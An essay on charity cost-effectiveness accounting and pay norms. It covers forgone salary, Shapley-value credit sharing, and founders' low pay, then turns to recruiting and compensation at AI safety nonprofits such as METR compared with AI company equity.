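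A commenter corrected Hartmann's arithmetic. If the employees had drawn full pay and donated €100 back, the charity would have spent €3,100 to save the life, so the employees' share is 100/3,100. The correction barely changes this example, but it matters when forgone pay is large. If the employees had given up €3,000, they would get all the credit for the life under Hartmann's original calculation, but only half under the corrected one, with the other half going to the donors.

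Hartmann also argues that employees on full market pay have a share of zero, because they are just doing their job. One commenter objected that the market wage itself depends on how many people want to do good. Suppose charities employ 200 people at $100,000 each, for a total of $20 million, and 100 of them chose the work for its impact. Without those 100, charities might have to pay $30 million for the same work. The 100 would then have saved donors $10 million, or $100,000 each, even though they all earn the market rate. The commenter called the numbers arbitrary, and the $100,000 is an average, since wages would hardly change if only one of the 100 left.

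Forgone pay measures only inputs, so it also leaves out how much the work is worth. On Hartmann's preferred usual-wage baseline, the programmer contributes $20,000 a year by working at the charity, and could have contributed as much by staying in the old job and donating 10% of the salary. Hartmann accepts that people should earn to give if it suits them better. But the programmer presumably changed jobs because the work seemed worth more than the money.

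### Dividing the credit

Suppose a donor and an employee together save one life, and neither could have done it without the other or been replaced by anyone else. Each has a counterfactual impact of one life, because nobody would have been saved if either had been absent. Each figure correctly answers a separate question, but they add up to two lives when only one was saved.

The Shapley value removes the double counting. It imagines the contributors arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds on arrival:

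| Order of arrival | Donor adds | Employee adds |
|---|---|---|
| Donor, then employee | 0 | 1 |
| Employee, then donor | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ |

The employee gets half the credit whether they gave up €100, €3,000 or nothing. That contradicts Hartmann's claim that an employee on full pay contributes nothing, at least when the employee is indispensable.

If a second candidate could do the job equally well, there are six possible orders of arrival, and the donor completes the team in four of them. The donor's share therefore rises to two-thirds, and each candidate's falls to one-sixth. With ten equally good candidates, the donor gets 10/11 and each candidate 1/110. Hartmann's figure of zero is therefore nearly right for someone who is easy to replace, but this result depends on the number of other candidates and not on the salary. The calculation also, oddly, gives the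 candidates who were never hired as much credit as the one who did the work.

The same issue arises with volunteers. A commenter imagined a paid employee who produces one unit of good and manages volunteers who produce another. The donor who funds the employee has a counterfactual impact of two and the volunteers have an impact of one, so there are three units of credit for two units of good. It felt wrong to Hartmann that with 10,000 volunteers, each producing one unit, the donor could claim 10,001. Shapley values would give the donor 5,001 and each volunteer half a unit. Hartmann knew of Shapley values but had never seen anyone use them in a cost-effectiveness estimate.

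Counterfactual impact is usually the better guide for someone deciding what to do next, provided they have a realistic idea of how others will respond. If an employee is indispensable to saving one life and quits because their Shapley share is only half a life, a whole life is still lost. Shapley values are more useful for reporting, when a charity, its donors and its staff all want to claim the same result.

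### Founders who make a charity look cheap

Charity evaluators usually divide results by spending, so a charity looks more cost-effective when its staff accept lower pay. Hartmann called this a race to the bottom and cited a founder who said their charity appeared less cost-effective than a competitor because the competitor's founders paid themselves less.

One commenter estimated how much low founder pay saves charities with budgets of $300,000 to $500,000. Two founders who each take $30,000 to $40,000 instead of a market salary of $80,000 to $100,000 save a combined $80,000 to $140,000, or roughly a quarter of total costs. If a charity that would cost $400,000 at market pay costs $300,000 instead and saves 100 lives, its reported cost per life falls from $4,000 to $3,000, and it saves a third more lives per dollar.

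The figure of $3,000 per life saved is accurate for a donor who funds the charity for another year with the same founders on the same pay. It is a poor guide to what happens if a founder leaves, or if the charity expands and has to hire people who want normal salaries. It also leaves out whatever else the founders could have done. Hartmann illustrates this with two charities that each save 1,000 chickens for €1,000, one using AI and the other using volunteers. He would credit a donor to the volunteer charity with perhaps 500 chickens. That discount makes sense only if the volunteers have something else useful to do. If they would otherwise have saved 300 chickens another way, the donation saves 700 additional chickens.

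The commenter who made the estimate proposed that evaluators count senior staff's pay at market rates, whatever they actually earn, and treat the difference as a donation. Hartmann wants much the same, but thinks large donors would have to require it, because a charity that made the change alone would look worse than its rivals. Giving What We Can has a narrower practice of budgeting salaries in full and, ideally, recording waived pay as income.

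If a founder has an approved salary of $90,000 but draws $35,000, both methods record a cost of $90,000 and a gift of $55,000. If the board has only ever approved $35,000, Giving What We Can's method records a cost of $35,000 and no gift, while market costing still adds the missing $55,000. Market costing accounts for more of the distortion, but somebody has to choose the market rate, which brings back the baseline problem. Giving What We Can's method needs no estimate because it uses a salary the employer has already set.

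The most useful rate for an evaluator is probably what the charity would have to pay a competent replacement. Freeman gave this as one reason for budgeting salaries in full. A founder's offers from banks or AI companies don't affect that rate. If plenty of good candidates would run the charity for $35,000, the right cost is $35,000, however much the current founder has given up.

These figures leave out other costs besides salaries. Another commenter noted that a new charity in effective altruism may depend on outside researchers, grantmakers, evaluators and fundraisers whose costs don't appear in its accounts, while an older charity like Sea Shepherd, which protects marine life, does most of this work itself. The new charity could look much cheaper per fish saved even if the movement as a whole spends twice as much. Hartmann agreed completely, and had left the point out because the post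 already seemed controversial enough.

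## How pay and giving norms affect hiring at AI safety organizations

A charity whose founders live on $35,000 may struggle to replace them. This problem is harder for AI safety nonprofits, because many of the people they want to hire could work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google instead.

### Pay in 2026

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of new AI models, probably pays near the top of the nonprofit range. In 2024 it advertised research engineering jobs at $180,000 to $420,000. Its March 2026 posting, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered $250,000 to $450,000, and more for exceptional researchers. By June METR had raised the range to $285,548 to $503,116. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile line-by-line commentary on a September posting for a cyberforensics job, reports a salary of $402,048 to $578,583. One EA Forum commenter put the median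 AI safety salary at $115,000, but that figure came from a chatbot.

Even so, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in summer 2026 that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but couldn't find enough talented people. It then had 35 staff, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. METR's president, Chris Painter, thought more AI company employees might join if regulation gave the field a clearer role, even though METR offers similar salaries but no stock. Barnes put more weight on money in an appeal for donations, posted as elizabethbarnes, where she wrote that fundraising limited recruitment "to some degree" because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

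Most of the pay gap between AI safety organizations and top AI labs is in equity. METR's *Careers* page describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" but lists no shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) put the average gross value of employee equity at $43.9 million per person, across about 5,300 employees. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives an average exercise price of $2.91 a share, at which exercising the options would cost only about $1 million per employee.

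That average doesn't show what a new recruit would get. Former employees hold some of the stock, and early employees hold a large part of the rest. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 early ones more than $100 million, so the typical holding is much closer to $10 million than to $44 million. Someone who joins now gets none of the past gains. Staff costs are a rough guide to current pay. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts them at more than $100,000 per person per month, or $1.2 million a year. That is about three times the middle of METR's June range, though staff costs often include stock, benefits and payroll taxes. Spending that much on each of 35 people would cost METR $42 million a year.

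Anthropic's IPO may also help nonprofits. Employees who leave the company keep their vested shares, and someone with $10 million can afford to work for METR. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reported that the company's seven cofounders had pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Some of that could pay for safety research elsewhere, though METR doesn't take money from frontier AI companies or their staff.

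### Many juniors, few seniors

MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They mainly described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each one can mentor only a few juniors, so organizations hire people who need little supervision and turn away promising candidates they would have to train. AI tools have made this worse, because experienced engineers catch bad AI-written code that juniors often accept.

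An April 2026 EA Forum review of published material on AI safety hiring describes the same imbalance. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet the reviewer expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete one in 2026. Generalist jobs, including operations work such as finance and recruitment, often attract hundreds of applicants but almost none who meet the employer's standard. Heads of operations are especially scarce. Employers want candidates with both experience and commitment to the mission, but mostly find people with only one of these.

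Neither source isolates the effect of pay. The MATS report doesn't discuss pay, and the reviewer mentioned it only in passing, as one reason student organizers prefer technical careers. An older EA Forum essay on labor economics argued that low pay would produce this pattern, because experienced people give up more money by joining a charity, are more likely to have children and mortgages, and may care less about the status and belonging that such jobs offer young people. But a young field that has grown quickly would be short of senior people at any salary, because few have had time to become senior. METR still had a shortage after raising pay by 12% to 14% between March and June, but that was a small change over a short period.

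Higher pay can also move people between AI safety organizations without adding anyone to the field. One forum commenter recognized about half of METR's staff as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and thought they would probably be working on a related project if METR didn't exist. The field gains a researcher if METR outbids a hedge fund for someone, but if it outbids another safety nonprofit, the field gains only the difference in how much that person contributes in the two jobs.

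### What a higher salary buys

A worked example from the EA Forum shows how raising pay can bring diminishing returns. A job yields 100 units of impact if it pays €200, 200 units at €300 and 210 at €400. The last column below assumes the employer has €1,200 to spend and can fill as many jobs as that covers.

| Pay | Impact per post | Gain from the last €100 | Impact from €1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
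| €200 | 100 | – | 600 |
| €300 | 200 | 100 | 800 |
| €400 | 210 | 10 | 630 |

At €300 the employer can fund four posts and gets the most impact per euro. But if it has only enough senior staff to supervise three, three posts at €300 yield 600 units and leave €300 unspent, while three at €400 yield 630. The higher salary is worth paying unless the spare €300 could buy more than 30 units elsewhere. An organization in the position Barnes described, with money available and people scarce, should therefore pay more than the salary that maximizes impact per euro.

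The point where higher pay starts to help less also differs by role. A fellowship that rejects 97% of applicants has little reason to pay more, but an organization looking for a head of operations might. A commenter on Hartmann's post wanted lower pay in general, because many qualified people in effective altruism can't find jobs in the movement and lower salaries would let the same money fund more jobs. Hartmann replied that the job should go to whoever is best at it, especially in hard-to-fill fields like AI alignment. The commenter's view is plausible for roles with many qualified applicants, and Hartmann's for roles that are hard to fill.

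Paying more only for hard-to-fill roles can cause resentment. In a 2017 survey of leaders in effective altruism, about a third worried that a higher salary for a new hire would force them to raise everyone else's. If a charity with ten employees on $100,000 hires an eleventh at $150,000, then raises the others to match, the extra cost grows from $50,000 to $550,000 a year.

The labor economics essay suggested offering about $100,000, as a compromise, to a candidate who could earn $75,000 at an ordinary nonprofit or $150,000 at a company. The essayist was much less sure what to do about people who could earn $1 million, a case that is now common in AI safety.

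### Low pay as a test of commitment

Some people think low pay improves the applicant pool by deterring people who don't care about the mission. One respondent to the 2017 survey doubted that higher salaries would attract better people, because they thought the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic. Low pay also reassures some donors. A commenter on Hartmann's post was far more willing to give when staff accepted lower pay, and admired a fund manager who took no salary. The manager replied that their investments had done very well and that, at worst, they would have to take a boring job in finance.

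Willingness to work for nothing is evidence that someone can afford to, as well as evidence of commitment. A committed researcher with two children and a mortgage may refuse a salary that a less committed one with family money accepts. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell, observed that some people needed much more pay than others even when they believed strongly in GiveWell's mission. Low pay also puts off people with good alternatives more than people without them, so it may select for weaker candidates along with dedicated ones. One forum user pointed out that companies rarely offer 20% below the market rate in the hope of finding employees who believe in the product.

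Employers have other ways to learn about a candidate. The people MATS interviewed relied most on having worked with the candidate, or on the word of a trusted colleague who had. Working with someone for several months probably reveals more about their motives than seeing how they react to a salary figure. But this works mainly for people who are already in the field's networks. An experienced manager from outside may have few convincing ways to show their motives besides taking a large pay cut.

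### A 10% gift on top of a pay cut

Giving norms can make a pay cut feel larger or smaller, depending on whether the candidate already donates. The programmer who moves from a $200,000 salary to $100,000 is a simple example. The table ignores tax.

| Programmer | Keeps in the old job | Keeps at the charity | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 10% in both jobs | $180,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Gives 10%, then counts the pay cut instead | $180,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
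| Gives nothing in either job | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Starts giving 10% at the charity | $200,000 | $90,000 | $110,000 |

An existing pledger loses slightly less by moving, because their donation shrinks with their salary. Counting the pay cut as a donation would save them another $10,000, but Giving What We Can doesn't allow this. The outsider in the last row is the most likely to be put off, since they encounter the giving norm only on joining the movement and then have to give up $10,000 on top of the $100,000 pay cut. AI safety organizations would have to recruit many of their senior operations staff from outside the movement.

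No one knows how many candidates would turn down a job over $10,000, which is small compared with the Anthropic stock they would give up. They may be put off less by the money than by the feeling that a large sacrifice still isn't enough. An employer can avoid the problem by leaving giving out of recruitment, whatever its staff think should count toward the pledge.

### A low offer, or a market offer with optional waiving

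Hartmann would rather charities offer market salaries and let employees choose how much to give back. Some organizations already do part of this. Hartmann cited 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that sets pay by nonprofit benchmarks and lists further voluntary cuts on its website.

Suppose a charity has ten employees who would each accept $100,000, and the market rate is $150,000. Paying the lower rate costs $1 million a year. Offering the market rate costs $1.5 million if nobody waives any salary and $1.25 million if half of them waive the full difference. If half do, offering the market rate is worthwhile only if it improves hiring by at least $250,000 a year.

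One of Hartmann's critics expected people to waive less salary than they would give up by accepting a low offer, because waiving requires a conscious decision. The critic compared this with organ donation and retirement saving, where far more people take part when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in. Hartmann answered that making low offers would then amount to tricking people into giving more than they would choose to. That seems too strong, since candidates can see the salary and decline the job. But the comparison does suggest that some of the savings from low pay come from people who never really considered whether to give the money.

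A market offer also opens the job to people without savings. Someone without savings who supports relatives, or who has to rent a home near METR's office in Berkeley, where its researchers work on site, has to turn down the low offer. An employee with savings can accept either offer and waive part of the higher one. The same critic didn't see a large problem here, because most salaries in effective altruism are in the top few percent worldwide, but a salary can rank that high and still not cover rent in Berkeley or support for relatives.

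Employees have that freedom only if nobody expects them to use it. If a manager waives a third of their own salary, a junior researcher on their team may reasonably wonder whether keeping full pay will affect the next contract. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, wrote that some colleagues donate part of their pay and that the organization may have this in mind when it sets salaries. If so, employees who keep everything take more than their employer planned, even if nobody mentions it.

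Publishing the waivers would add to the pressure, as another commenter pointed out in response to Hartmann's suggestion that donors could favor charities whose staff give money back. Hartmann proposed publishing only the total, but in a charity with two employees, each can subtract their own waiver and learn the other's. Larger employers can avoid most of this pressure by letting only payroll staff see individual waivers.

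A harder problem is that layoffs may spare whoever is cheapest. Suppose one researcher's work is worth $160,000 a year to the charity, another's is worth $150,000, and both have salaries of $100,000. If the second waives half, the charity's net gain is $100,000 from the second researcher and $60,000 from the first, which favors keeping the second. But the second can end the waiver once the first has been laid off. Staff who notice that cheaper colleagues keep their jobs may also waive salary to protect their own. Basing layoffs on full salaries avoids both problems, but it ignores a saving that might have lasted.

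### When funders outbid the organizations they fund

Like AI companies, funders draw people away from nonprofits. In an EA Forum discussion about GiveWell's salaries, a board member of the research group Rethink Priorities described a "steady drumbeat of top talent" leaving that group and a former employer for funders, including GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. Funders can pay more because their budgets are less tight. Nonprofits also worry that donors will see high salaries in their public tax filings and stop giving. The board member, who had also worked on the donor side, added that giving money away is easier and more enjoyable than raising it, so funders shouldn't need to pay more to attract equally good people.

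The Coefficient Giving grantmaker defended higher pay. The funder compares its salaries with those of similar foundations, and it had begun offering severance to staff who leave voluntarily, so that good pay doesn't keep them in jobs they want to leave. Several colleagues had since left for lower-paid jobs at nonprofits. The grantmaker also thought rising salaries in animal advocacy had made that field more professional and reduced harassment, because employers with more applicants can more easily replace a problem employee.

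These examples come mostly from outside AI safety, and the balance may be different within it. According to the April 2026 review, only a few dozen people worldwide make grants in the field, which is too few for its needs, and inexperienced people often fill the posts. Moving a good researcher into grantmaking could therefore be worthwhile, but the pay difference is poor evidence for this because it partly reflects which employer has the looser budget. A funder that wants its grantees to keep their best people can offer those organizations bigger grants for salaries.

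One participant proposed that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving publish what their employees earned before joining and after leaving, and ask employees what jobs they would otherwise have taken. That would show whether high pay mostly draws people from companies or from other charities, which is also the main uncertainty about METR's salaries.

### Jay Bailey's promise

Pay may also influence people who think they are indifferent to it. Jay Bailey, who was applying for a safety job at a frontier AI company, worried that the money would distort the decision. Bailey therefore promised several close friends or relatives to donate all the extra pay from such a job compared with a less lucrative one. Almost at once, the job became much less appealing, even though Bailey had no offer yet and already lived well below their means. Bailey noticed the effect only by comparing the job's appeal with and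 without the extra money.

This is one person's introspection, but anyone with a similar choice can easily repeat the test. Bailey recommends it to everyone who is thinking of joining a frontier company to reduce the risk of extinction. Bailey recognizes that it would be poor advice for most careers, because people who give away every extra dollar have little reason to earn more, but weakening that incentive is the purpose here.

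The promise needs a baseline, like any estimate of forgone pay. Someone who took a $1.2 million job at a company over a $400,000 job at METR would owe $800,000 a year before tax, but nearly $1.1 million if the alternative were a $115,000 job at a smaller nonprofit. Setting the baseline before an offer arrives leaves less room to adjust it later. Bailey also gave readers permission to ask, even in front of others, whether the promise was being kept.
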